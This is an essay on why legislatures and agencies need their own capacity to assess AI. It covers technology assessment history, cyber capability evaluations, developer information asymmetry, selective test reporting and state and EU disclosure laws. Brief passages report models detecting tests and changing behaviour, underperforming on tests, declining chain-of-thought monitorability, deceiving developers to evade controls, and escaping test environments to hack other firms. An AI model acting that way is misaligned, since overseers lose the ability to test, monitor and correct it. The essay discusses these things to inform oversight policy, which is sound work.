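# Why governments need their own capacity to assess AI: technology assessment in legislatures and agencies

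## What is technology assessment, and what does it ask about AI?

Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely good and bad effects, which a public body carries out or commissions to inform its decisions. Most assessments end with policy options, which are possible courses of action presented with their advantages and drawbacks but without a recommendation. The term "technology assessment" came into use in the US Congress in the 1960s, and several European parliaments now have offices that do this work. Artificial intelligence is hard for these offices to assess because private companies build the most capable systems, replace them every few months and hold most of the information about them.

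Suppose a legislator has to vote on a bill that would require companies to get government approval before releasing their strongest AI models. She needs to know what current models can do, whom their use helps or harms, and what would change under this bill, a weaker one, or no law at all. The developers, the organisations that train the models, can tell her a good deal about what their own models can do, but they have a stake in her vote. In 1963, Representative George Miller, who chaired the House science committee, described much the same position when speaking about the executive branch's space and defence programmes: "We have to take a great deal on faith." *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a history by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress, quotes his remark.

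### Definitions

Accounts of technology assessment usually start with the U.S. Congress' *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972*, which created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The office advised Congress until 1995. Congress told it to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of applying technology. The office had to identify impacts, trace cause and effect where it could, find other ways of reaching the same goal, compare their impacts, and point out where more data was needed. Congress accepted that the office would report before the evidence was complete, since it asked for early indications of probable impacts. It also asked about applications, which directed the office to study how people use a technology as well as the technology itself.

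Technology assessment has never had a single agreed definition. In 1969 the National Academy of Sciences called the concept "by no means a unitary one". It explained that some supporters wanted to know how new technologies would affect the environment, others wanted to weigh total costs against total benefits before a technology spread, and others hoped to find civilian uses for space and defence research. Representative Emilio Daddario, who had introduced an early bill on the subject, offered a description in 1967 that still works well. He wanted policymakers to have a balanced appraisal of desirable, undesirable and uncertain consequences, as "an aid to, and not a substitute for, judgment".

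Sceptics suspected that assessment would mainly hold technology back. The National Academy of Engineering shared that worry when it began its own study, but trials with nearly 50 participants convinced it that the method could help legislators. Resources' *The Genie in the Bottle*, a commentary on the new Act, added that markets can also neglect useful inventions, so an assessment may speed up a technology as well as slow it down.

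### Capability, impact and options

People who argue about AI policy often confuse three questions: what a system can do (capability), how its use affects people, jobs, security and institutions (impact), and what a government could do in response, including nothing (options). Each question needs a different kind of evidence, and the answers can differ widely, as they do for AI-assisted cyberattacks.

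Evidence on capability comes largely from evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Governments pay most attention to evaluations of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests these models, reported the results of one evaluation in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

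Such findings go out of date quickly. According to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 concluded that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people. By April a model had completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network, and by December two models had completed its hardest simulation.

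The institute ran the Zero Energy test with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. The simulation had no security team on watch, and a setup error gave the model a head start. As Thesis9 points out, the test therefore doesn't show that a member of the public could use the released product to hack into a real company. Switching off the safeguards makes sense for measuring capability, because a determined attacker may find a way around them. But the test doesn't show how many attackers will do so, whom they will target or how often defenders will stop them.

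Those are questions of impact, and the evidence on them comes from incidents. In 2026 that evidence lagged well behind test results. The Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned in June that frontier AI could transform cyber operations within months. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that by late September software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but observers had seen no comparable rise in attacks. Anyone judging by incidents alone would have concluded that little had changed. Two months later Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency explained that attackers were combining widely available hacking software with cheap open models, or with access bought from illegal resellers, and were exploiting no new weaknesses (Martin 2026, *UK cyber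 agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

The damage depended heavily on factors outside the models. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a technology assessment by the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, describes a February 2026 case in which a low-skilled attacker used commercial AI services and stolen credentials to compromise devices that had weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication. When the head of the NCSC launched its annual report, he likewise blamed vulnerabilities that organisations had tolerated for too long and that attackers could now find and exploit at scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

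Forecasts of AI's impact on cybersecurity are correspondingly imprecise, giving legislators a likely direction of change but not its size. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC considers it highly likely that AI will make hostile actors faster and more efficient, and unlikely that it will fundamentally change their goals. The National Academies' *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* announced an expert consultation's judgement that near-term advances will probably favour attackers. The consultation itself, *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), describes the possible changes in the balance between attack and defence as significant and difficult to measure.

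GAO identified four policy goals and offered a "menu" of 16 options, with the opportunities and considerations for each. Some concern AI directly, such as requiring a person to authorise consequential actions that an AI security tool initiates. Others, such as better use of fundamental cybersecurity practices, would be worth considering even if frontier models had never existed. Testing models could not have produced this menu on its own. For example, whether to require human authorisation depends partly on how fast attacks move, but also on how much harm a mistaken shutdown would do and who would bear it.

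Technology assessment, in turn, depends on measurements of what AI can do. GAO's stated methods were a review of literature and agency documents, interviews, and a multi-day meeting of experts, but not model tests. It also found no widely accepted criteria for evaluating what generative AI can do in attack or defence. OTA could not have run model tests itself, because the U.S. Congress barred it from operating laboratories or test facilities. An assessment office on the 1972 pattern therefore needs either the developer or another part of government to measure the capabilities of frontier AI.

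### Audits, company assessments and lobbying

An auditor checks conduct against a standard. GAO does both audits and technology assessments, so the two are easy to confuse. In one audit, GAO found that 10 of 23 federal agencies had met all the AI requirements that applied to them, 12 had met some, and one was exempt. Another audit, *Privacy Risks Associated with AI*, measured how far guidance from the White House budget office addressed ten privacy challenges that experts had identified. GAO convened an expert panel for the privacy audit, as it does for assessments. But that audit ended with a recommendation that the budget office give agencies more direction, as HSToday's *GAO: Gaps in Federal AI Privacy Guidance Prompt Call for OMB Action* reported, whereas the cybersecurity assessment left the choice open.

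Developers can assess their own products carefully, and much of what outsiders know about frontier models comes from system cards, the documents in which developers report their own tests. But a developer is deciding whether and how to release one product, so it has little reason to compare the release with a subsidy, a licence or a ban, or to study what happens when ten rival products reach the same labour market. Public assessments have usually started from a problem instead. A survey for the National Science Foundation, cited by a speaker at a 1975 American Bar Association meeting, found ten times as many assessments that started from a problem as from a new technology.

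Lobbyists choose facts to support a conclusion they have already reached, even if those facts are accurate. Expert testimony can be slanted in the same way without any dishonesty. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees too often took advice from the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend the money if Congress approved it.

### Why a legislature and an agency need different things

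An executive agency wants findings it can act on within its own remit. An agency that advises on network security, for example, can use a capability result almost at once. After the Zero Energy test, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which told organisations that frontier models had changed their risk calculus.

A legislature has to decide which agency gets which powers, what to pay for, and whose interests come first when they conflict. It also has to judge proposals from agencies that have more expertise than it does. Representative Chuck Mosher told the House in 1972 that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies". Using the agencies' studies does not solve the problem. The National Academy of Public Administration observed in 1970 that most assessments covered few direct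 consequences outside the agency's own programmes or legal duties, and considered indirect consequences only in technical and economic terms. For example, a cybersecurity agency that studies AI has no particular duty to examine its effects on employment or schools.

Congress found that its existing support agencies were not designed to supply adequate, timely and independently developed information about the impact of technology. In the 1972 Act, it created an office inside the legislative branch to do this. Executive departments had to give the office information on request, but it took its assignments from congressional committees, its own board or its director.

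### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

An assessment can be correct and still have no effect on a decision. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) give the best-known explanation in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, which draws on research on environmental advice. They argue that information influences decisions only when its audience finds it salient, credible and legitimate. Salient advice answers a current question in time for the decision. Credible advice is scientifically plausible and technically adequate. Legitimate advice comes from a process that the people affected by the advice regard as unbiased and fair to their concerns.

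The argument starts with one scientist advising one decision maker, where the danger is that the scientist studies something the decision maker has no use for. If a second scientist disagrees with the first, the decision maker has to choose whom to believe. If there are more decision makers with different interests, they will ask who set the agenda. Real assessments have failed in these ways. Governments largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment because it addressed questions that didn't much interest them, and developing countries challenged the early work of the UN's climate panel because few of their scientists took part.

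All three qualities depend on the audience's judgement, so the same report can pass with one group and fail with another. Judgements of credibility are especially indirect, because people who cannot check a technical claim, as most legislators cannot with AI, rely on the process, the participants and the organisation's record.

Cash and colleagues also found that raising one quality often lowers another. If politicians help frame the questions, the answers become more relevant, but opponents can say that politics has tainted the science. Scientists who work in isolation protect their credibility but may lose touch with the decision. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), the group made a stronger claim in a 2003 follow-up, that most efforts to enhance one quality come at the expense of the others. *Demand is the Hard Part* also applies the scheme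 to OTA and concludes that the office earned credibility and legitimacy but never salience.

The trade-off can be avoided. In southwest Nebraska, farmers and state officials chose the questions for a computer model of their shrinking aquifer, federal and university scientists built it under peer review, and local technicians supplied readings from wells. Wider participation improved both the data and acceptance of the results. The evidence for the whole scheme comes from cases like this one in water management, El Niño forecasting, crop research and fisheries, along with workshops and earlier literature. The researchers offer no formula for the right balance, and none of their cases involved a few companies controlling access to what was being studied. For AI, the scheme is better used as a list of ways an assessment can fail than as a tested theory.

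It does fit the cybersecurity example. GAO began its assessment in May 2026, according to EPTA's *Artificial Intelligence For Cybersecurity*, an entry in the project database of a network of parliamentary assessment offices. GAO released the report on 20 November, and the Zero Energy result came out 11 days later. GAO had already named attacks that AI agents carry out with little human input as an emerging trend, so its analysis still held. The six months of interviews and expert meetings gave the report much of its credibility, but they were also long enough for its account of the strongest models to become outdated.

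### The public bodies involved

Several kinds of organisation do parts of this work:

- parliamentary technology assessment offices, which study effects and set out options for legislators;
- legislative research services, such as the Congressional Research Service, which answer members' questions, often within days or weeks;
- audit agencies, such as GAO, which check the performance of public bodies and sometimes write technology assessments too;
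- government testing institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and its counterpart in the US Commerce Department, which run evaluations of AI models;
- executive agencies with a field of their own, such as the NCSC, which turn findings into warnings, guidance or rules;
- national academies, which stand outside government but convene expert committees at its request.

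## What do AI developers know that governments do not?

Developers know what data they trained a model on, how it did in unpublished tests, which stronger models they have yet to release, what has gone wrong and how customers use the product. Governments usually find out only if a company chooses to tell them or is legally required to. Economists call this an information asymmetry, meaning that one party to a decision knows relevant facts that the other does not.

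### What developers hold

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the International AI Safety Report, treat this asymmetry as a separate problem from gaps in the science. Even if researchers understood AI perfectly, policymakers would still lack facts that sit inside companies. The main ones are these:

- **Training data.** Companies usually limit what they share about their datasets and how they acquired and processed them. Researchers have shown that filtering the data can keep a model from learning dangerous material, for instance about biological threats. A government that cannot see the data cannot check whether a developer took that precaution.
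- **Internal test results.** The developer sees every run, including the abandoned ones. Outsiders mostly see the system card.
- **Unreleased models.** Leading companies use systems internally that are more capable than anything they sell. Outsiders cannot build their own for comparison, because a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.
- **Incidents.** Companies keep reports of specific safety failures. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, list these among the records that only companies can see, along with user logs, fine-tuning data and internal performance measures.
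- **Use logs.** These record what people ask and how the model answers. They matter because tests can miss harm that appears in use. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, models that researchers had tuned to sound warm made 10 to 30 percentage points more errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well as the others on standard benchmarks.

Companies could disclose any of this now, but other questions about AI can't be answered from anyone's files. Researchers often cannot trace how a model gets from an input to an output, and in experiments some models have done worse on tests than they could have. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) contrasts frontier models with COMPAS, a program that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS is a fairly simple statistical model that its maker keeps as a trade secret,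 so forcing the maker to publish it would solve most of the problem. If a frontier model can detect a test and change its behaviour, even full access to the model and its training records may not show what it would do outside the test. Rost rated only six cases, alone, and offers the pattern as a hypothesis. Still, it suggests that a government needs both the power to demand documents and researchers who can run new experiments.

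### Why a regulator may not know what to ask for

Outsiders can learn about a product on the market because users complain about it, academics probe it and competitors take it apart. They can't learn this way about a model that only the developer's staff use, even though it may have fewer safeguards than the public version and more access to the company's systems.

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe a circular problem in regulating internal deployment. A regulator normally establishes that an activity falls within its jurisdiction before demanding information about it. Jurisdiction over internal deployment, however, can depend on how much computing went into training, what the model can do and whether staff rely on it for real work. The regulator needs those facts to establish jurisdiction but has no authority to demand them until it has done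 so.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in Congress in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Those are strong powers, but officials would have to know which company to ask. The bill also bans companies that do not comply from deploying their models, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. A company could therefore run a very capable internal model for years in breach of the bill, and nobody outside the company would find out unless an employee spoke up or the company released the model.

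Legislators can partly break this circle by drafting the law differently. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to register before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, so the regulator has a list of companies, though it still does not know which internal models they have. Kwon and Casper point to industries where government oversight starts much earlier, such as nuclear power, where plants have government inspectors on site, and drug development, where companies submit their trial protocols before testing begins.

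### How an honest company can still mislead

Even a developer that answers every question truthfully still chooses which tests to run, how much effort to put into them, when to stop and what to publish, and each choice can change readers' impressions.

OpenAI's system card for its o3 model shows how much the choice of test can matter. The card included a test of virology skills in which models troubleshoot laboratory protocols. OpenAI used a format with a single correct answer per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. A reader would have concluded that the new model was no better at this work. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models in a harder format that required them to pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The card could hide this gain without anyone acting in bad faith. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio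 benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025), which reports both sets of results, notes that OpenAI had stated which format it used and that SecureBio published its recommended method only afterwards.

A model's score depends on the prompts, tools and number of attempts that testers give it. Testers who make little effort will get a low score, which on a test of dangerous skills makes the model look safe. Testers working towards a launch date are also tempted to stop at the first reassuring result.

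Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro illustrates the choice of what to print. It compared the model's scores on chemical and biological tests with those of earlier Gemini models but left out human experts. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. (The experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, so that comparison is rough.)

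The best evidence that companies select results comes from commercial rankings. Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, let a few favoured companies test several versions in private and publish only the score of the one they preferred. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) names Meta, Google and Amazon as the main beneficiaries and estimates by simulation that trying ten versions raises the best score by about 100 points. In experiments on the site, submitting several versions gave an advantage even when the underlying models were identical.

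Outsiders can work out how much private selection of results could affect a model's leaderboard lead, but public data cannot show whether a company did it. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) offers a statistical check that identifies published leads small enough for such selection to explain. It does not claim that any company selected its results.

### A worked example of selective reporting

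The numbers in this example are invented. Imagine 1,000 new models, of which 300, or 30%, are dangerous. A dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing a safety test, and a safe model has a 90% chance.

If each developer runs one test and reports the result whatever it is, 60 dangerous models and 630 safe ones pass. A pass therefore lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 30% to about 9% (60 of 690).

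Now suppose each developer runs five independent tests and reports only a pass. A dangerous model fails all five about 33% of the time (0.8 to the fifth power), so about 202 of the 300 dangerous models get at least one pass, as do practically all of the 700 safe ones. Among models with a reported pass, 202 out of 902, or about 22%, are now dangerous. The developer's announcement that its model passed a safety test is as true as before, but it is much weaker evidence of safety. With unlimited tests, every developer could eventually get a pass, and the announcement would be no evidence of safety.

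Extra testing does no harm in itself. If the developer had to publish all five results, five passes would put the estimated risk far below 0.1%, while one pass and four failures would put it above 99%. A government that sees only one pass cannot tell these cases apart.

Suppose the government then runs one independent test. About 40 of the 202 dangerous models and 630 of the safe ones pass, so a model that passes has about a 6% chance of being dangerous. This one test lowers the risk more than the developer's five did because the government sees the result whether the model passes or fails.

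The 6% figure holds only if the tests are independent. If the government borrows the developer's questions, or both tests overlook the same skill, dangerous models that passed the first test will tend to pass the second. In the extreme case, the second test only repeats the reported pass, and the risk stays at 22%. If dangerous models can recognise any test and pass as often as safe ones do, the risk stays at 30% however many tests a model passes. The example assumes the starting risk and the pass rates, but a government would have to estimate them.

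### How much companies publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose, using 100 indicators that cover how each company built its main model, the model itself, and its use and effects. The average score was just under 41 out of 100, compared with 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how their models are used and what effects they have. None adequately explained how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers could not tell how much of a high test score came from memorized answers.

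The fall from 58 to 41 overstates the decline in transparency, because Wan and colleagues changed the indicators, added companies including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, and had to collect the information themselves for six companies. Still, some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined how AI's effects on society are evaluated. These effects matter more to most legislators than laboratory scores. The study checked 186 reports that developers issued when releasing models, and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely from third parties, for seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. The developers' reports covered these subjects sparsely,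 and their coverage of bias and environmental impact was declining. Outside researchers covered bias and harmful content better, but only developers can say with authority where their data came from or what a model cost. In interviews, developers said they gave such disclosures low priority unless disclosure helped to sell the product or satisfy a rule.

System cards have gaps even where they are most detailed. Reed and colleagues compared the cards for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests that came out after the cards. At least one card fully or partly met 16 of the 23 criteria. No card met the other seven, which included giving a sample question, describing fully how testers drew out the model's abilities, and stating what result would have proved the conclusion wrong. Reed and colleagues chose these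 cards partly because they contained enough detail to compare, and some rival companies had published no card for their main models.

System cards often state that outsiders have tested a model, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that many of them mention these evaluators only in general terms and include little about their methods.

AI companies remain difficult to compare in late 2026. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) examined what the latest system cards and research from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI disclose about monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. All three companies publish something on the subject, but Anthropic defines and measures several key concepts differently. An official could read all three companies' documents and still be unable to tell which company's models are easiest to monitor.

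### How dependence shapes policy

Legislators have to vote even when they cannot check what companies tell them, so they rely on people who have the knowledge they lack. A committee that wants to hear from someone who has trained a frontier model will usually have to invite a developer's current or former employee. Committees in 1963 similarly heard from scientists with a stake in the programmes under review.

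Citation counts give some idea of how lopsided the supply of AI expertise is. Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five large AI companies and six leading US universities. The companies wrote fewer papers, but theirs were cited 119,845 times, compared with 78,858 for the universities. In research on safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities.

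Company researchers also decide which questions get the most attention. Only 4% of the corporate papers and 6% of the university papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, or medical and financial uses. Since the university share was also low, corporate self-interest is probably not the whole explanation. Academics have little access to the data such work requires. A legislative adviser who follows the most-cited research will learn a lot about testing models before release but little about what happens to people afterwards.

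Citations measure influence among researchers and are only indirect evidence of influence over laws. They do not show how much companies spend on lobbying or how many bills they help to write. But lobbying and help with drafting would both be more effective when governments depend on companies for information. A lobbyist who gives a busy office accurate figures on the cost of complying with a bill is helping that office. If nobody supplies equally good figures on the harm the bill would prevent, the costs will get more weight in the debate.

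A company that offers draft text for a bill also offers definitions, and a bill's reach can depend on a single word. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require large developers to review their risk assessments when deciding to use a frontier model "extensively" inside the company. Kwon and Casper point out that neither law defines the word. Both laws also let the developer decide when a model has changed enough to require a new disclosure, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI relies on the developer's judgement of which changes are material. Kwon and Casper do not suggest that companies wrote these provisions, and flexible wording can be sensible when the technology changes quickly. But a legislature without its own experts would struggle to propose a better threshold, and might not notice if a company suggested one that exempted its own models.

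### The case for relying on developers

Developers are still the best source on their own models because their staff built them and can run experiments that nobody else can afford. They also have reasons to be accurate, since a company that deceives a regulator risks being sued and losing its customers' trust. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) accepts that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if no outsider can check, but considers the incentives to mislead weak.

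Some companies have accepted outside scrutiny that they could have refused. In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models, examine their most capable internal models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that METR did not need the companies' approval to publish, although METR's report left out some supporting context without marking each omission. Unwelcome results also get published, such as a notable decline in how well the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can be monitored.

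Companies also have legitimate reasons for some secrecy. Bengio and colleagues accept that withholding training data can protect intellectual property, a competitive position or security. Publishing the questions from a test of a model's bioweapons knowledge could help people who want to build such weapons, or let future models learn the answers. But these are mostly reasons to keep information from the public, and they apply less to a government that can store it safely. *STREAM (ChemBio)* suggests that a company could withhold a sensitive detail and have a third party vouch for it.

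The case for reliance is weakest on completeness, because reputation and liability discourage false statements but do much less to make a company volunteer bad news that nobody would otherwise discover. Bengio and colleagues note that courts may find it hard to trace a harm to a particular design choice, partly because companies do not publish full information about how they manage risk. The lack of information that liability is meant to correct therefore also weakens liability. Wan and colleagues found that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of their index. They suspect that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one.

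### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

In late 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI who were testing unreleased models separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Governments urgently needed to know about these weaknesses, and Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) say they promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

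On 2 December, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. But the National Security Agency (NSA), which helps protect the government's most secret networks, urged the operators of those networks to "immediately accelerate" the move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The NSA did not say which systems were affected. Edoardo Persichetti, who has done research in mathematical cryptography, called such a warning "quite rare" in an interview (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

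Outside experts could not tell which discovery the agencies meant. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published research on a theoretical attack against lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the newer methods, and the warning might have referred to that. On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, said that the discovery was new and valid, concerned algorithms in current use, and was separate from the lattice research. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, but does not report whether British cryptographers checked the mathematics themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI identified themselves as the discoverers on 5 December, but they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery,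 so the public cannot judge how promptly they reported it.

A government with no cryptographers and no close intelligence partner would have known nothing about the weaknesses before 2 December. After that, ordinary engineers could have listed the systems that still used older methods and begun to replace them, as the NSA advised. The post-quantum standards are public and, according to the two companies, unaffected by the weaknesses.

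Such a government could not have confirmed that the weaknesses were real or worked out which of its own systems they exposed. If the companies had approached it directly, it would have had to take their word or show a dangerous secret to an outside expert. It also could not have judged whether the lack of an immediate threat applied to its own secrets, some of which may need to be kept for decades. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later.

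A government without cryptographers would have had particular trouble deciding how fast to move. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. The NCSC, which knew of the same discovery, kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for Britain's highest-priority systems. Both schedules may be reasonable for the organisations that chose them, but such a government would have had no good way to decide which one to follow.

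## Can disclosure rules and outside auditors close the gap?

A government without its own AI experts can order developers to report what they know, or have private auditors check the developers. By December 2026, California, New York and the European Union had passed reporting laws, and the White House had persuaded six companies to hire auditors. These measures give governments facts they would otherwise lack, and cost the public much less than a testing institute. But officials still have to work out whether a company's filing is true and complete, and someone has to judge the auditors.

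### What the main laws require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It replaced a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 before convening experts to advise him. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists what the legislature left out of the new law, including a compulsory means of shutting a model down. The legislature also dropped a plan to let the state's Attorney General write further rules, and the Department of Technology instead recommends changes to the legislature.

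*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind the law. Companies have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the supporting evidence, while public bodies check their claims.

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. About every three months, they send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The Attorney General can sue a large developer that breaks its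 own framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk.

Each company writes the framework it must follow. The law lists subjects the framework must cover, such as how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, but sets no minimum level of safety. A developer that promises little can therefore comply easily, while one that promises a lot takes on more legal risk. The revenue threshold also leaves a gap because a research company with a very capable internal model but few customers would escape most of the duties.

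New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles California's SB 53 but allows larger fines for repeat violations and gives companies less time to report incidents. Companies will report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Kwon and Casper point out that both states receive summaries of risk assessments without the underlying test data, and that neither law provides for independent verification.

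The EU's AI Act gives officials stronger powers. Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of the model's training data and keep technical documentation, which the European Commission's AI Office can demand. Developers of the most capable models must also notify the Commission, test their models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that this group includes any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Both sets of duties have applied since August 2025, though providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

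Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules. It can first request documents. If those don't settle whether a company has complied, or if it needs to investigate a risk that could affect the whole EU market, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through its programming interface or source code, and can ultimately order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a company that supplies misleading information or refuses access.

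| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office of the European Commission |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| Can the recipient test the model? | No | No | Yes |
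| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Duties and enforcement powers in force |

A company with $50 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion in Europe, while in California it could be fined $1 million, or 0.002% of its revenue, for a single violation. The Californian fine would matter little to a large developer, although the lawsuit and the publicity might well concern it.

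Even the European Commission's powers are weaker over models that a company keeps internal. Kwon and Casper explain that, under the code of practice that spells out the AI Act's duties, a developer files a detailed report when it puts a model on the market. For an internal model, the main document is the company's general safety and security framework. The Commission needs a reason before it can ask for more.

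### Incident reports and whistleblowers

A safety framework describes what a company intends to do, and a test summary covers the tests it chose to run. The company has less control over incident reports because the law defines which events it must report and when. But the company still writes the report and usually has to notice the incident first. California also lets members of the public report incidents, which helps when a failure affects users but not when it happens inside the company.

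A great deal depends on the definition of an incident. SB 53 covers four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, which the law defines in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
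- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Suppose a model escapes from a test environment and breaks into another company's database, but nobody is hurt. Representative Sara Jacobs said in November 2026 that companies' models were breaking out of test environments and hacking other firms. Unless the model deceived its developer in the way the fourth item describes, the developer's lawyers could reasonably conclude that California requires no report. But regulators would learn more from a near miss like this than from most published test scores. Ziosi lists better reporting of serious incidents among the things California still has to arrange.

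The public will also learn about incidents late and in little detail. California's public records law exempts companies' reports, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymous, combined information, starting in 2027.

Whistleblowers can reveal what a company left out of its filings. An employee may know that the company ran a test five times and reported one result, or that managers overruled the safety team. SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff who tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the ban on retaliation covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds something alarming must rely on more general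 labour law.

The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions of its own, as Kwon and Casper note, although New York's general labour law protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety. The EU applies its general whistleblower directive to breaches of the AI Act.

These channels matter more in California because the state has few other ways to find out whether companies comply. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by an advocacy group, says that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. That seems right for routine enforcement, but it makes the law sound weaker than it is, because any of several hundred employees could expose a company that lies in a filing. Employees won't report an inadequate test, however, if they sincerely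 believe it is sound.

Someone in government also has to understand the complaint. If an employee says that a test was too easy to show how skilled a model is at designing viruses, the official who receives the tip must decide whether it describes a serious danger or an ordinary disagreement between scientists. An agency with no specialists could ask the company to explain, but it would then be relying on the account it was trying to check.

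### What an outside audit can establish

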